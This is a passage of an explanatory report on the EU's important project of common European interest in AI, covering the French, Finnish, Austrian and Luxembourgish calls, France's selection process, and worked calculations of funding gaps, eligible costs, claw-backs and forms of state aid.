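The difference makes sense because even a small chip project needs clean rooms and machines, while a small AI project can spend most of its budget on salaries and rented computing. By setting the lower AI threshold at €10 million, France opened the project to software companies that could not qualify for the chip call. It still required central projects to be large in both calls.

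Clubic also reports that semiconductor applicants must not have already received aid for the project or started work on it. The second condition reflects a general principle of EU aid law that public money should change what a company does, so AI applicants will probably face a similar condition. This is awkward for a start-up whose project is also its main product, because the company cannot stop developing it while preparing an application. The practical solution is to define the project as a new stage of work with its own start date.

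Some companies could have considered both calls. The French government wants the semiconductor project to produce technologies that reduce the energy use of data centres, which is close to the AI call's field of energy efficiency. A new chip clearly belongs in the semiconductor call and a better training method in the AI call. A company that designs the two together would have to split the work between the calls and avoid claiming the same costs twice.

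### What Finland, Austria and Luxembourg chose

Finland, Austria and Luxembourg are among the eight participating states that do not plan to aid direct participants, and their calls differ considerably.

| Call | Statuses offered | Minimum size | Money | Open in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, AI | Direct participant, associated partner | €100 million; €10 million for companies and €4 million for public research bodies as associated partners | National aid, individually notified for direct participants | 28 July to 9 September |
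| France, semiconductors | Direct participant, associated partner | €150 million; €40 million | National aid, individually notified for direct participants | 16 July to 1 September |
| Finland, AI | Associated partner, indirect partner | None in the call | National aid under the GBER | 3 June to 5 August |
| Austria, AI | Associated partner | €1 million | No new money | 3 July to 4 August |
| Luxembourg, AI | Associated partner | None in the call | National aid under the GBER, where available | 4 May to 5 June |

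Austria went furthest, accepting only projects that already have public funding or a conditional promise of it. This is almost the reverse of France's semiconductor rule. The funding must generally run until at least 31 March 2028, and the partner keeps its status only while the funding lasts. Austria's research agency can check an application against a list of formal questions, and the ministry then invites every project that passes this check to the matchmaking. The participating states make the final decision together.

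This requires almost nothing of Austria, which has no new grants to finance and no aid files to negotiate with the Commission. Its companies still gain contacts, visibility and a view of what other participants are doing. Austria also joined the states designing the project. The Austrian call document listed seventeen participating states in early July, without Austria, but by September Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană salută elaborarea primului proiect important de interes european comun* included it among the nineteen, along with Romania.

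Austria adds little research that would not have happened anyway, because the projects already exist and other programmes pay for them. Anything new has to come from the cooperation. Austrian companies must also cooperate, share and report without being paid for it, and some will reasonably decide that the contacts aren't worth the work.

Finland and Luxembourg offer money within limits they know in advance. Neither has to defend a €100 million project in Brussels or reserve a large sum for one company while the Commission deliberates. Luxembourg's choice is easy to understand, since few companies there could carry a central AI project. Finland has more industry and probably gives up more. A Finnish group that wants to scale up a new AI technology cannot get notified IPCEI aid at home, though it could apply through a subsidiary in a state that offers direct status. The work and jobs would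 then go to that state.

Finland, Austria and Luxembourg also depend on the states that fund central projects, because their associated partners each need a link to a direct participant and none of the three countries will have one. This puts French direct participants in a strong position when they look for partners, and gives France a reason to choose companies that will use that position to build real cooperation. A French group that signs a dozen letters of intent and then works mainly with its usual suppliers would meet the formal requirement but weaken the project for everyone else.

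## How France chooses its participants

France chose its participants in two rounds, a survey in the winter of 2025–2026 and a call for full applications in the summer. Only applicants to the summer call could become direct participants or associated partners.

### The winter survey

The Direction générale des Entreprises (DGE) presented the call for expressions of interest on 10 December 2025 and closed it on 30 January 2026. The Service de l'économie numérique, the department that handled the online form, listed four aims:

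- to get as full a picture as possible of what private companies were planning in AI and how much they might invest;
- to collect proposals from those interested in taking part, for research and first industrial deployment carried out in France;
- to gather ideas for the design of the European project, which was still under way;
- to choose the companies that could attend the matchmaking event planned for March 2026.

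Companies could win only a place at that event. But the DGE also intended to use the answers to defend French interests in its talks with the other states, so even companies that already had partners had a reason to reply. French officials would have found it hard to argue for a field in which no French company had shown interest.

The form was four pages long. Each company described its project, its intended users and markets, the technical work and the scientific obstacles. It also stated where the work would take place, what resources it needed and which partners it had already found. Officials wanted only a brief account of the business model and budget, but the company had to state how much public money it was requesting and explain why that money would change its plans. Officials also asked how to measure the scheme's impact, which seems more like a request for advice than a way to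 assess applicants.

Each applicant had to attach a one- or two-page summary in English, free of confidential information, for companies in other countries to read. It gave the project's total spending base, any existing partners, and the kinds of partner and technology the applicant was looking for. The imaginary sensor firm that predicts machine breakdowns might have written that it planned to spend €16 million, could train one model across several plants without moving their data, and needed a maker of industrial computers and two manufacturers with ageing presses. It would have been wise to leave out how the method works, since some readers would be competitors.

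The DGE planned to announce the results in mid-February, about two weeks after the deadline. That left enough time to check that a project fit the scope and might interest a foreign partner, but hardly enough to test its business plan. An invitation to the event was therefore only weak evidence that the government would later back the project.

### Companies that missed the winter round

A company that missed the winter round could very probably still apply in July. Sophianet describes the summer call as open to companies and research bodies that want either status, and FrenchWeb addressed its August guide to companies still working out whether they fitted. The DGE had presented the winter round as a way to choose companies for the matchmaking, and did not describe it as a preliminary selection for participation.

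The call specification could contain a stricter rule, but that would have made little sense for public laboratories. The winter survey focused on private companies, whereas the summer call reserved a place for public research bodies and set a lower minimum project size for them.

Newcomers had a practical disadvantage because they had missed the March event and had to find foreign partners on their own. They may get another chance at matchmaking after the national rounds. Austria's research promotion agency wrote in July 2026 that projects selected in those rounds may then join European matchmaking and help form consortia (FFG, 2026). France planned the same order for chips, with ministers promising European matchmaking to the applicants they preselect (*France 2030 : lancement d’un appel à projets*, 2026).

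### The summer application

The summer call required much firmer commitments than the winter form. According to Alliancy, applicants had to justify credible investments and put figures on the economic benefits. Sophianet reports that they also had to demonstrate benefits for jobs and the development of the French AI industry.

| Subject | Winter form | Summer call, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | State of the art and scientific obstacles | A high level of innovation |
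| Partners | Potential partners, if any | Cross-border cooperation |
| Finance | A brief budget and the public money needed | Credible investment, with detailed forecasts |
| Benefits | Suggested indicators of impact | Figures for economic benefits, including jobs and investment |
| Status | Direct, associated or indirect | Direct or associated |

It is unclear how much weight each criterion carries.

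The forecasts probably require the most new work. FrenchWeb tells companies to prepare one scenario with aid and one without, each with its cash flows, investment, running costs and revenues. They also have to state their cost of capital and their main assumptions about the market, and show how the results change if those assumptions are wrong. FrenchWeb appears to draw this list from the DGE's general guidance on IPCEIs, so the AI call's requirements may differ in detail.

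A company seeking direct status also had to consider the file that France would send to the European Commission. The states planned to start showing drafts to the Commission in September, so a direct applicant that had not started on its funding-gap and competition figures by the French deadline would already have been late.

Applicants also had to consider the wider goals of France 2030. France 2030's first-quarter financial report (2026) gives an average of 15.5 full-time jobs created after a project for every million euros invested. At that rate, €10 million of aid would lead to 155 jobs. A software company may be unable to promise that many, because it can serve thousands of new customers without hiring in proportion. It could instead estimate the jobs its technology would support in other firms, but a jury will find that number harder to check.

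The plan is also behind on two of its own targets. It is meant to devote half its money to emerging companies and organisations and half to decarbonising the economy, and one project can count towards both. By the end of March 2026, emerging players accounted for a little under a third of the money committed, and decarbonisation for 28%. This gives officials a reason to favour start-ups and projects that reduce the energy AI uses, though neither target is a reported criterion of the AI call. The €100 million minimum for direct participants makes it harder to favour start-ups.

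### Work already begun and aid already received

The AI call very probably has a rule on early starts, like the one Clubic reported for the semiconductor call. The block exemption that associated partners normally use requires a company to apply in writing before work on the project begins.

Under EU rules, work begins when construction starts or the company makes a commitment it cannot reverse, such as a firm order for equipment. A feasibility study does not count. The sensor firm could spend the summer comparing model designs on paper, but it should not sign a three-year contract for computing power until it has applied, and preferably not until it knows the rules for its file. If it had started work in the spring, its winter form would probably not protect it, because the state awarded no aid through that round.

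A company that has already won a national AI grant, for example under "Pionniers de l'IA", would at least have to show that its new project covers different costs. A complete ban on other public funding seems unlikely, given the EU rules on combining aid.

### From the jury to the contract

France 2030 uses one procedure for all its grants and repayable advances. A jury of experts examines the applications. The prime minister then approves the winners, which legally commits the money. One of the plan's four operators signs a contract with each winner and pays in instalments as the work proceeds. The operators are Bpifrance, the environment agency ADEME, the National Research Agency (ANR) and the Banque des Territoires. Bpifrance is the most likely operator for the AI call, since it receives the applications for the semiconductor call.

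By 31 March 2026, the state had committed €42.0 billion under France 2030, the operators had signed contracts for €36.6 billion, and recipients had received €18.1 billion. Most of the difference is normal, because projects last for years. A small part of the approved aid is also expected never to be paid, and payment forecasts now allow for the uncertainty of IPCEI projects in particular.

The French steps alone can take more than six months. In an earlier France 2030 call for AI clusters, the experts finished their recommendations on 23 April 2024 and the prime minister signed the decision on 4 November, according to ANR. That year was unusual, since President Macron dissolved the National Assembly in June and a caretaker government ran the country for much of the summer. Still, if the IPCEI-AI jury finished at the end of September 2026 and the prime minister took as long, the signature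 would come in mid-April 2027. Under the European schedule, the first projects could start before then.

Before giving their final opinion, the experts in the clusters call also requested more information on seven applications and had two others resized. Resizing could cause problems in the AI call, where a company's status depends on the size of its project. If the jury asked a company to cut a €105 million project by a tenth, the project would fall below the minimum for a direct participant. The company would then have to add new work or accept associated status, which has lower aid rates.

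For the AI call, the jury would have struggled to review several hundred pages of forecasts per company in the three weeks before pre-notification was due. The government probably relied heavily on what it had learned in the winter, or began showing drafts to the Commission before it had finished choosing. Either way, companies that officials already knew would have had an advantage.

### Where an application can fail

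Foreign partnerships are hard to arrange because each state selects its own companies. FrenchWeb reports that French applicants had to be ready to work with organisations selected in the seventeen other states then involved. Many of those selections were still under way in July, so an applicant could not be sure that its partner would be selected. The sensor firm might build its application around a German company that Germany then rejects. It would be safer if it also negotiated with a second candidate for the same role, even if that meant months of talks that produced no partnership.

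A partner in name only will not help an application much. Luxembourg requires the collaboration to be genuine and substantial, according to its government portal, Guichet.lu, and French officials have good reason to be as strict. The jury could reasonably ignore a yearly workshop between the sensor firm and an Italian university. But the cooperation would be part of the project if the university supplied breakdown data from types of machine that no French plant has, and the firm could not test its model without that data.

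Proving that aid is necessary is more awkward, because the company has to show that the project would lose money without public support while also persuading the jury that its investment is credible and that customers will want the product. Forecasts that are too optimistic undermine the case for aid, but if they are too pessimistic, the jury may ask who will pay the company's own share.

Selection depends heavily on what a company would do without aid. It might cancel the project, shrink it, delay it by several years or move it to another country, and it must explain which and why. Its answer must also match what it has told others. For example, a start-up that assured investors its product would launch in 2027 whatever happened will struggle to convince the state that it cannot launch without a subsidy.

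An application can also satisfy French officials and still be rejected by the European Commission. France wants jobs, investment and a stronger national industry, whereas the Commission looks for benefits outside the companies that receive the aid. An aerospace group that promised 300 jobs in Toulouse and a faster design process for its own aircraft would meet many of France's criteria but offer other European firms almost nothing. It could, for example, commit to publishing its test method or opening its data platform to outside companies, and give a date and an expected number of users, since a vague promise to "share knowledge" would probably not persuade officials.

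The call was open for six weeks, or 32 working days, 21 of them in August, when many French and Italian companies close or run on reduced staff. In that time, a direct applicant needed board approval for a project of at least €100 million, commitments from foreign partners, and economists to build the forecasts. A start-up's founders can work through August, but they may still have to wait for other companies' legal departments to respond. Luxembourg and Austria left their calls open for only about a month, but neither asked for a central project with a full financial forecast.

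A newcomer with a better project could therefore lose to a better-prepared company from the winter round. France could have reduced this risk by publishing the specification in the spring, without changing the deadline.

### The money available

France does not appear to have announced a sum reserved for this call. Sophianet reports only that the scheme will mobilise large investments through France 2030. The French government did promise additional money within that plan for the semiconductor project, but its announcement gave no figure.

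The closest figure to a French budget for the IPCEI-AI is the €655 million that the prime minister promised in June for AI in general. The share intended for the IPCEI-AI, if there is one, is unknown. If all of it went to direct participants and each received a little over €60 million, the average public funding per company in the 2023 cloud IPCEI, it would pay for about ten companies and leave nothing for associated partners or any other AI policy. France can therefore probably afford fewer than that, unless it adds money from elsewhere.

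Boero could not clearly find the €655 million in the 2027 budget bill, but that does not settle the matter. France 2030 has its own budget "mission", a group of programmes that serve one policy. The French government's *Projet annuel de performances*, an annex to the 2026 budget bill, covers that mission. The 2027 annex would be a better place to look for the money than the articles of the bill, although a total for the mission would still not show how much the government had set aside for one call.

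France 2030 still had uncommitted money when the call opened. At the end of March 2026, this was about €12.1 billion of its €54.2 billion, though the government may already have had plans for much of it. France 2030 forecast new commitments of €3.5 billion in 2026, €3.8 billion in 2027 and €1.4 billion in 2028. The promised €655 million equals almost a fifth of the 2026 figure, so it would be a large but possible commitment.

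The drop in 2028 could matter more to applicants than the total. If France commits the aid in 2027, the AI projects will compete for the largest of the three yearly amounts. If negotiations in Brussels delay the decision until 2028, the projects will compete for little more than a third as much, unless the government adds money to the plan.

### The outcome by December 2026

It is unclear whether France had published any names or application numbers by early December 2026. Press reports on the launch came out before the deadline, so they could not include them. It is also unclear how many companies France chose for the matchmaking after the winter round.

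France may have chosen participants even if it has not published a list. The government may have told companies privately and begun pre-notification with them while waiting for the prime minister to sign the formal decision. It would also have a reason to keep a provisional list private, since the Commission can still object to a project and a company can withdraw.

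## How the amount of aid is calculated

A direct participant can receive at most its project's funding gap (the amount the project needs to break even) or its eligible costs, whichever is lower. Associated partners normally receive a fixed share of their costs, so most of the calculation doesn't apply to them.

### Proving a market failure

The company first has to prove a market failure. FrenchWeb took its four kinds of market failure from a DGE paper, *Important Projects of Common European Interest, a European industrial policy tool* by Seux and Spyratos (2024). The Commission's competition officials explain what proof they expect in the *Project Portfolio* (2026), the template for a direct participant's main file. This working document does not bind the Commission, but applicants should still take it into account.

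A company that claims uncaptured benefits has to leave out any it can capture. If the imaginary sensor project saves a manufacturer a week of lost production, the manufacturer will pay for that through its subscription, so the saving is not a market failure. The knowledge of how to train one model across rival plants can count as one, because engineers take it with them when they change jobs and a patent may protect only part of it. Officials treat a promise to publish results as a spillover commitment, which the company owes in return for the aid, and not as proof of a market failure.

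The sensor project has a better case for a coordination failure, where investments must happen together. Manufacturers will not fit sensors to old machines until they know the model works, and the developer cannot make it work without readings from those sensors. But officials do not accept organisational complexity as a coordination failure, so the argument fails if the developer could simply negotiate contracts with five manufacturers willing to join for a reasonable fee.

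To show poor access to finance, the company needs evidence about the project itself, such as a bank's refusal to lend. Officials expect stronger evidence from large companies than from small ones. A company that wants a grant also has to show why a loan would not solve the problem.

Environmental gains count if customers would otherwise use a more harmful technology. A developer might halve the electricity needed to train a model, for example. But the developer pays for its electricity, and European power stations pay for their carbon emissions, so prices may already reflect much of the gain.

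Officials warn that a market failure does not by itself prove that a company needs aid. The European Commission may also presume a market failure in each project once the IPCEI as a whole meets the criteria. The argument about market failure therefore probably affects the amount of aid less than the forecasts do, though it can affect whether the state should offer a grant or a loan.

### What the company would do without aid

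Aid must not pay for something the company would do anyway or compensate it for the normal risks of business. The amount of aid, like the selection, therefore depends partly on what the company says it would do without aid, which officials call the counterfactual.

The counterfactual has to assume that no member state gives any aid. A French group cannot claim that it needs €30 million from France because Germany would offer €25 million. Otherwise, companies could use each state's offer to justify asking the next for more.

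If the company has a real alternative, the European Commission compares the expected profits of the two projects. Suppose the sensor developer could instead sell a simpler product for one type of machine and make €5 million in today's money. To choose the European project, it would need enough aid to cover that project's loss and the €5 million it gives up. A profitable alternative therefore raises the aid a company can justify, which gives the company a reason to exaggerate the alternative's profits. An alternative can also lower the aid. If the project means a telecoms operator no longer has to replace old equipment, the operator should count the saving.

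To check these claims, officials ask for internal documents that predate the aid application, such as board presentations and studies. Small and medium-sized companies may instead state that they have no alternative project. Start-ups therefore don't have to document plans they never made, but officials have less evidence to check.

### The funding gap

Money that arrives in five years is worth less to a company than the same sum today, because its investors expect a return for waiting and for taking risks. At a discount rate of 10%, €110 next year is worth €100 now. The *net present value* of a project is the sum of all its cash flows after discounting, with spending counted as negative. If the result is below zero, the project earns less than investors require, and the company would normally turn it down. The funding gap is the size of that shortfall. For a company with no alternative project,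 the formula is:

Funding gap = Σ Cₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ − Σ Rₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Cₜ is what the company invests in year t, Rₜ is its revenue minus running costs that year, and r is the discount rate. Revenue includes licence fees and any savings the project brings to the company's own operations.

The discount rate is the company's *cost of capital*, the average yearly return that its shareholders and lenders expect. The European Commission's *Guidance on funding gap calculation and reporting*, written for an earlier IPCEI, gives this formula:

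Cost of capital = E / (D + E) × (rf + β × ERP) + D / (D + E) × (rf + DP) × (1 − T)

E is the company's equity and D is its debt, so the two fractions are the proportions of its funding that come from each. Shareholders expect the return on a safe investment (rf) plus a premium for owning shares (ERP), which is multiplied by β, a measure of how strongly the company's shares move with the market. Lenders expect the safe return plus a different premium (DP). The company deducts the interest it pays from its profit before that profit is taxed at rate T. For example, a company with 80% equity, a safe return of 3%, a β of 1.4, a share premium of 6%, a lending premium of 3% and a tax rate of 25% has a cost of capital of about 10%.

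Suppose an industrial group takes on a much larger version of the sensor project. It spends €60 million on research and first deployment now and another €60 million a year later. From year 2 to year 6 it earns €25 million a year after running costs, and then it withdraws the product. Its cost of capital is 10%, and without aid it would do nothing comparable. The example leaves out tax, which a real file has to include.

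| Year | Cash flow (€ million) | Value of €1 today | Present value (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −60 | 1.000 | −60.0 |
| 1 | −60 | 0.909 | −54.5 |
| 2 | +25 | 0.826 | +20.7 |
| 3 | +25 | 0.751 | +18.8 |
| 4 | +25 | 0.683 | +17.1 |
| 5 | +25 | 0.621 | +15.5 |
| 6 | +25 | 0.564 | +14.1 |
| Total | +5 | | −28.4 |

Without discounting, the project makes a profit of €5 million over six years on an investment of €120 million, a return of about 1.2% a year. Investors who expect 10% would refuse to fund it. If the state pays the funding gap of €28.4 million at the start, the group earns exactly 10%. "Breaking even" therefore includes a normal return for investors. Seux and Spyratos note that a company can regard a project as profitable even when its net present value is zero.

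States usually pay aid in instalments, so officials check that its discounted value is below the funding gap and that the nominal sum is below the eligible costs. If the group received half the aid immediately and the other half after a year, the total could come to about €29.7 million, because the second half is worth less today.

Under ordinary EU rules for research aid, a large company can receive at most 60% of its eligible costs and a smaller one 80%, according to Seux and Spyratos. An IPCEI has no such cap. The cap would not affect the sensor project, whose funding gap is about a quarter of its costs. The group would need the IPCEI mainly because an IPCEI can also fund first deployment. The lack of a cap matters to projects that expect little revenue for a long time, which may be why companies associate IPCEIs with very generous aid.

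### How much the assumptions matter

The table below shows the funding gap, in millions of euros, for different forecasts of yearly net revenue and different costs of capital.

| Cost of capital | €20 million a year | €25 million a year | €30 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 41.6 | 23.1 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 45.6 | 28.4 | 11.2 |
| 12% | 49.2 | 33.1 | 17.0 |

At 10%, lowering the yearly revenue forecast by €1 million adds about €3.4 million to the gap. If the group expected yearly revenue of €33.2 million, it would have no gap and could receive no aid.

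The discount rate has a smaller effect over this range, but companies still have good reason to argue about it. A venture investor might want 15% from such an uncertain project, which would make the gap €39.3 million. But officials require the company to use its own general cost of capital, without a premium for the project's risk. If the company doesn't justify its figure properly, officials can calculate one from public data on its industry. An unlisted start-up has no share price from which to estimate β, so it may use the industry figures published by Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University.

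The same project can therefore justify different amounts of aid for different companies. A large telecoms group with a cost of capital of 7% would have a funding gap of €20.3 million, while a start-up at 12% would have one of €33.1 million.

A company cannot leave revenue out of its forecast just because it is uncertain, but it can adjust the forecast for the project's risk. If the sensor model has a one-in-five chance of failing completely and would otherwise earn €25 million a year, the expected revenue is €20 million a year. The gap then rises to €45.6 million. This approach seems legitimate because the European Commission considers the probabilities of different scenarios when it compares a project with an alternative, but the company would have to justify the one-in-five figure.

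The gap may be most sensitive to how long the product is expected to sell. One more year of €25 million in cash flow would cut it from €28.4 million to €15.6 million. The forecast should cover the product's whole life. If the forecast ends earlier, the company has to add a *terminal value*, an estimate of what the project will earn afterwards. The standard formula is CF × (1 + g) / (r − g), where CF is the last year's cash flow and g is its yearly growth from then on. If the sensor project kept earning €25 million a year indefinitely, its terminal value would be €250 million in year 6, or €141 million today, and the gap would disappear.

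AI companies can reasonably argue for a short product life, since a model may be out of date within a couple of years. But its data, software and methods often make the next model cheaper to build, and officials want the company to include that benefit in the terminal value too. If the sensor group expects its know-how to save €10 million on a successor in year 6, its funding gap falls by about €5.6 million. It is hard to estimate what a method will contribute to a product nobody has designed yet, so I expect companies and officials to disagree about this more than about salaries or equipment.

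### Which costs are eligible

The European Commission sets out the eligible costs in an annex to the IPCEI Communication. For the sensor project, they might include the following.

| Type of cost | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility studies and permits | A study of whether factory networks can carry the sensor readings | Excludes research done before the project |
| Equipment and buildings | Computers beside the machines; a test hall | Depreciation during research and first deployment, in proportion to use |
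| Materials and supplies | Parts that researchers wear out in tests | Only what research and first deployment use |
| Patents, licences and outside research | A licence for a university's training method | Market prices |
| Staff and administration | Engineers and data scientists | Only work directly for the project |
| First industrial deployment | Installing and redesigning the model in a dozen plants | The deployment must contain important research, and running costs must relate to it |
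| Other costs | Special insurance for tests on working machines | Only if the project cannot do without them |

Rented computing power is often one of the largest costs in an AI project. It isn't listed in any of the categories, but would probably fit under supplies or outside services. The company would need a supplier's quote and a justified estimate of the computing hours, and it would have to separate computing for research from computing for paying customers.

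Officials reject flat rates, such as adding 10% for overheads, so the company has to itemise its administrative costs. For staff, it gives the number of months each type of employee will work and their expected pay.

The costs of mass production are never eligible for aid. However, the funding gap calculation includes them, along with the revenue from mass production, which reduces the gap. This is why the sensor group enters €25 million a year after running costs.

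### Why aid can cover all eligible costs but not the whole project

Aid may cover all of a project's eligible costs, but these are only part of what the company spends. The Direction générale des Entreprises rules out aid for 100% of the project's total costs.

For example, a battery company might spend €100 million on research and first deployment, which are eligible for aid, and then €300 million on a full-scale factory. The factory's revenue would repay its own cost with a normal return but cover none of the earlier spending. The funding gap would then be €100 million, so the state could cover all the eligible costs. The company would still finance the factory, which is three quarters of the total cost.

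A software company also spends €100 million on research and first deployment, and its later revenue only just covers the cost of serving customers, so its funding gap is €100 million too. But it has no factory to build, so if the state covered the full gap, the company would contribute almost nothing. The Communication requires "important co-financing" by the company in all but exceptional cases, and this project would probably not meet that requirement.

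Officials measure co-financing by dividing the aid by the project's lowest cash balance, which shows the most money the company has spent at any point without yet recovering it from revenue. The sensor project's balance is lowest after the second payment, at minus €120 million. The aid is €29.7 million in two instalments, so the ratio is about 25% and the group funds the other three quarters. For the software company, the ratio would be close to 100%. The template sets no maximum ratio, and the Commission takes account of the sector and of smaller companies' circumstances.

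AI companies are therefore less likely than battery makers to recover all their eligible costs, even though the same rule applies to both. AI companies that run large models for customers may still need to invest heavily after deployment, which would strengthen their case for recovering the full amount.

Past IPCEIs are only roughly consistent with this. For the seven that the Commission had approved by the end of 2023, figures from Seux and Spyratos imply that public money made up between 23% and 46% of the sum of the maximum approved aid and the expected private investment. The cloud project, the closest to software, had the highest share.

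In France's Nano 2022 programme, which includes the first microelectronics IPCEI and other chip projects, companies planned to invest €5 billion, of which €3.3 billion was eligible for aid. The state promised €886 million, or 27% of the eligible costs and 18% of the investment. Local authorities and European programmes also contributed.

### What happens if the project earns more than expected

If the sensor project earns €30 million a year instead of €25 million, its true funding gap was €11.2 million. The state paid €28.4 million, so €17.2 million of the aid was unnecessary. Under a claw-back rule, the group would have to return some of the excess.

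The European Commission may ask a state to introduce such a rule, and its officials tell direct participants to expect one. The rule applies only if the project, with the aid included, has earned more than the company's cost of capital. Small and medium-sized companies are normally exempt unless they receive exceptionally large amounts of aid.

RVO's *Clawback-Mechanism for the IPCEI Hydrogen* (2022), a proposal for later hydrogen projects, describes the clawback used in Hy2Tech, the hydrogen IPCEI that the Commission approved in July 2022. The state takes a share of the surplus equal to the aid divided by the eligible costs, up to 60%. For the sensor project, with all its spending eligible, that share is about 25% after discounting. The state would recover €4.3 million of the unnecessary €17.2 million, in today's money, and the group would keep €13 million.

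The coordinator of the hydrogen proposal recommended a flat 60% instead, which would recover €10.3 million. The two versions differ most for projects like this one, where aid covers only a small part of the costs. The Hy2Tech rule gives a state that financed a quarter of the project a quarter of the extra gain, which would make sense if the state had invested as a shareholder. But the state paid only because the company said that the project would otherwise lose money, which suggests that it has a claim to a larger share of the gain than of the costs. The argument for letting the company keep some of the extra gain is that it would otherwise have little reason to make the project a success.

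The sensor group would probably pay nothing under the hydrogen proposal, which covers only companies with more than €50 million of aid in one state. The European Commission (2023) also announced a claw-back for projects in the cloud IPCEI that received large amounts of aid, but its announcement gave no threshold or percentage. France's total budget for that IPCEI was €39.53 million, according to the European Commission's *Authorisation for State aid pursuant to Articles 107 and 108* (2025), and it went to two companies. If the hydrogen threshold had applied, France could not have recovered anything from either company. It is unclear what threshold the IPCEI-AI will have.

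The timing also makes recovery difficult. Under the hydrogen proposal, an independent auditor approves the project's accounts each year, and the state starts testing for a surplus two years after first deployment ends. In the sensor example, even at €30 million a year, the project would have no surplus until year 5, and almost all of it would come in year 6. If the group stopped selling the product after year 5, the state would have almost nothing to claim.

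By the time a large surplus appears, the company may have spent the money or run into other trouble. The proposal therefore requires a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the company does not. A state may instead use an account the company does not control, with yearly transfers. The repayment cannot exceed the aid plus interest.

A claw-back gives even honest companies a reason to make slightly pessimistic forecasts, because the state shares unexpected gains but not losses. Suppose the sensor group thinks that €20 million and €30 million a year are equally likely, so it forecasts €25 million and receives €28.4 million in aid. It falls €17.2 million short of its required return in the bad case but, with a 25% claw-back, exceeds it by only €13 million in the good case. On average it falls short by about €2.1 million, or €5.2 million if the state takes 60%.

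### Grants, loans and repayable advances

The form of aid should suit the market failure. If a project would be profitable but banks won't finance it, the European Commission expects the state to offer a loan or a guarantee. If the state also needs to share some risk, it should normally use a *repayable advance*, which the company typically pays back if the project succeeds. The Commission counts repayable aid in an application's favour.

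These forms of aid use up less of the funding gap than a grant of the same size, because officials count only the benefit to the company. Suppose the state lends the sensor group €30 million for five years at 3%, when a bank would charge 8%. The group saves €1.5 million a year in interest, and the savings over five years are worth about €6 million today. That €6 million, the loan's *grant equivalent*, counts towards the €28.4 million limit.

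The same example shows why a loan cannot make an unprofitable project viable. The group would need to borrow more than €140 million on those terms to close its funding gap, which is more than the project costs. Loans help companies that are short of cash, but the sensor project earns too little.

A repayable advance is closer to what the group needs because it protects the company if the model fails and returns money to the state if it succeeds. A claw-back works similarly, but the state must prove a surplus to recover its money. With a repayable advance, the company owes the money unless the project underperforms.

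France has provided aid in more than one form in past IPCEIs. The €886 million for Nano 2022 consisted of €686 million in grants and a subsidised loan of €200 million to Soitec, which makes materials for chips. In the cloud IPCEI, the European Commission approved direct grants for the participants, including the French ones. France 2030 can provide both grants and repayable advances. It is unclear which mix the government will offer AI companies, and applicants need to know this before they can judge an offer. The cloud IPCEI suggests that direct participants will receive grants, but advances would fit a tight budget better because the state would recover some of the money.

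### Combining aid and filling only part of the gap

A company may combine IPCEI aid with other public money, including EU funds. The total for the same eligible costs must not exceed the highest limit that applies to them, which is usually the funding gap. If the sensor group received €5 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, towards the same engineers' salaries, France could add at most €23.4 million. A separate grant can cover different costs, but the financial plan should still include it.

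A state may also offer less than the full gap. If France offered the sensor group €20 million, the project would still fall €8.4 million short of its required return. Officials ask companies in this position to explain why they would go ahead anyway.

If the group accepts €20 million in aid and finds no other money to cover its €28.4 million funding gap, an official may reasonably conclude that it never needed the full amount. The group could answer that the project has strategic value that is hard to forecast, such as a better position in a growing market. But that value also benefits the group, and officials may ask why the calculation left it out. It would be safer to reduce the project until €20 million closes the gap, as long as spending stays above the €100 million minimum for direct participants.

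### The incentive to forecast low revenue

A company that privately expects €30 million a year but forecasts €25 million can gain €17.2 million in aid. Under the Hy2Tech rule it would keep about three quarters of that even if the state later discovered the surplus, and below the hydrogen threshold it would keep everything. FrenchWeb warns applicants that deliberately low forecasts could lead to checks and repayment, but a partial repayment years later is a weak deterrent, so preventing such forecasts depends mainly on the checks before approval.

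Officials ask the company to split its revenue figure into sales volumes and prices, with evidence for each. The company must also name its expected customers and show that its profit margin is similar to those of comparable businesses. Officials do not accept a plan that has no commercial phase, or a very short one without a good reason. Cost savings count as revenue, so an aerospace company that develops AI for its own design work cannot claim that the project earns nothing just because it has no outside customers.

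Officials can't easily show that a forecast is too low when the market is new. They can check a battery maker's forecast against a long record of prices, but nobody knows what factories will pay in 2030 for a model that can learn a new machine in two weeks. One expert could forecast €20 million a year and another €30 million, both in good faith, and the resulting aid would differ by more than €34 million.

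Internal documents are probably the best evidence, because a company needs reasonably honest figures for its own decisions. They must predate the aid application, but this requirement helps less than it might because the DGE presented the French scheme in December 2025, more than seven months before the call opened. A company that drew up its business plan in spring 2026 already knew that a low forecast could bring more aid.

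States also carry out these checks at different times. Slovakia, in its *IPCEI Application Template* (2026), asks for the full funding-gap analysis only from companies it has preselected. A government that has publicly backed a company may be reluctant to challenge that company's figures, which would leave more of the checking to the European Commission.

In the guidance for the earlier IPCEI, Commission officials also refused later changes to the figures except to correct genuine errors. This stops a company from lowering its revenue forecast when it learns how much aid is available. The drawback for an AI project is that prices and competing models can change completely while the Commission examines the file. If a better American product appears in the meantime, the sensor group may have to accept aid based on revenue it no longer expects, or give up the project.

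## How national choices become one European project

France can choose the companies it wants to support, but those companies alone cannot form an IPCEI. The participating states have to combine their choices into one project that the European Commission will approve. They started work on the project in 2024.

### From a 2024 draft to nineteen states

The idea appears in *Draft on decentralised and federated infrastructure for artificial intelligence and services (AI)*, a July 2024 paper by the digital technologies working group of the Joint European Forum (JEF-IPCEI). The paper was not binding, and the group wanted governments to discuss possible projects with companies and researchers. The title suggests that the group was still thinking mainly of infrastructure. The states later split the idea into the IPCEI-AI for research and the IPCEI-CIC for computing sites.

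Nineteen states took part in the forum's discussions of digital technologies that year, according to the *Value Chain Description*, and thirteen of them endorsed the two projects in November. Nineteen states also back the IPCEI-AI today, though not necessarily the same ones. Germany took the lead in early 2025, according to Xpert.Digital's *This is what's behind the IPCEI-AI project*, an article on a German business consultant's website.

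The states finished the first version of the value chain description on 24 July 2025 and revised it two weeks later. The description gave every government the same scope for its national call, so that juries in Paris and Berlin would be choosing companies for the same project. The states also agreed that each selection should be competitive, transparent and non-discriminatory, but each government set its own budget, timetable and minimum project size.

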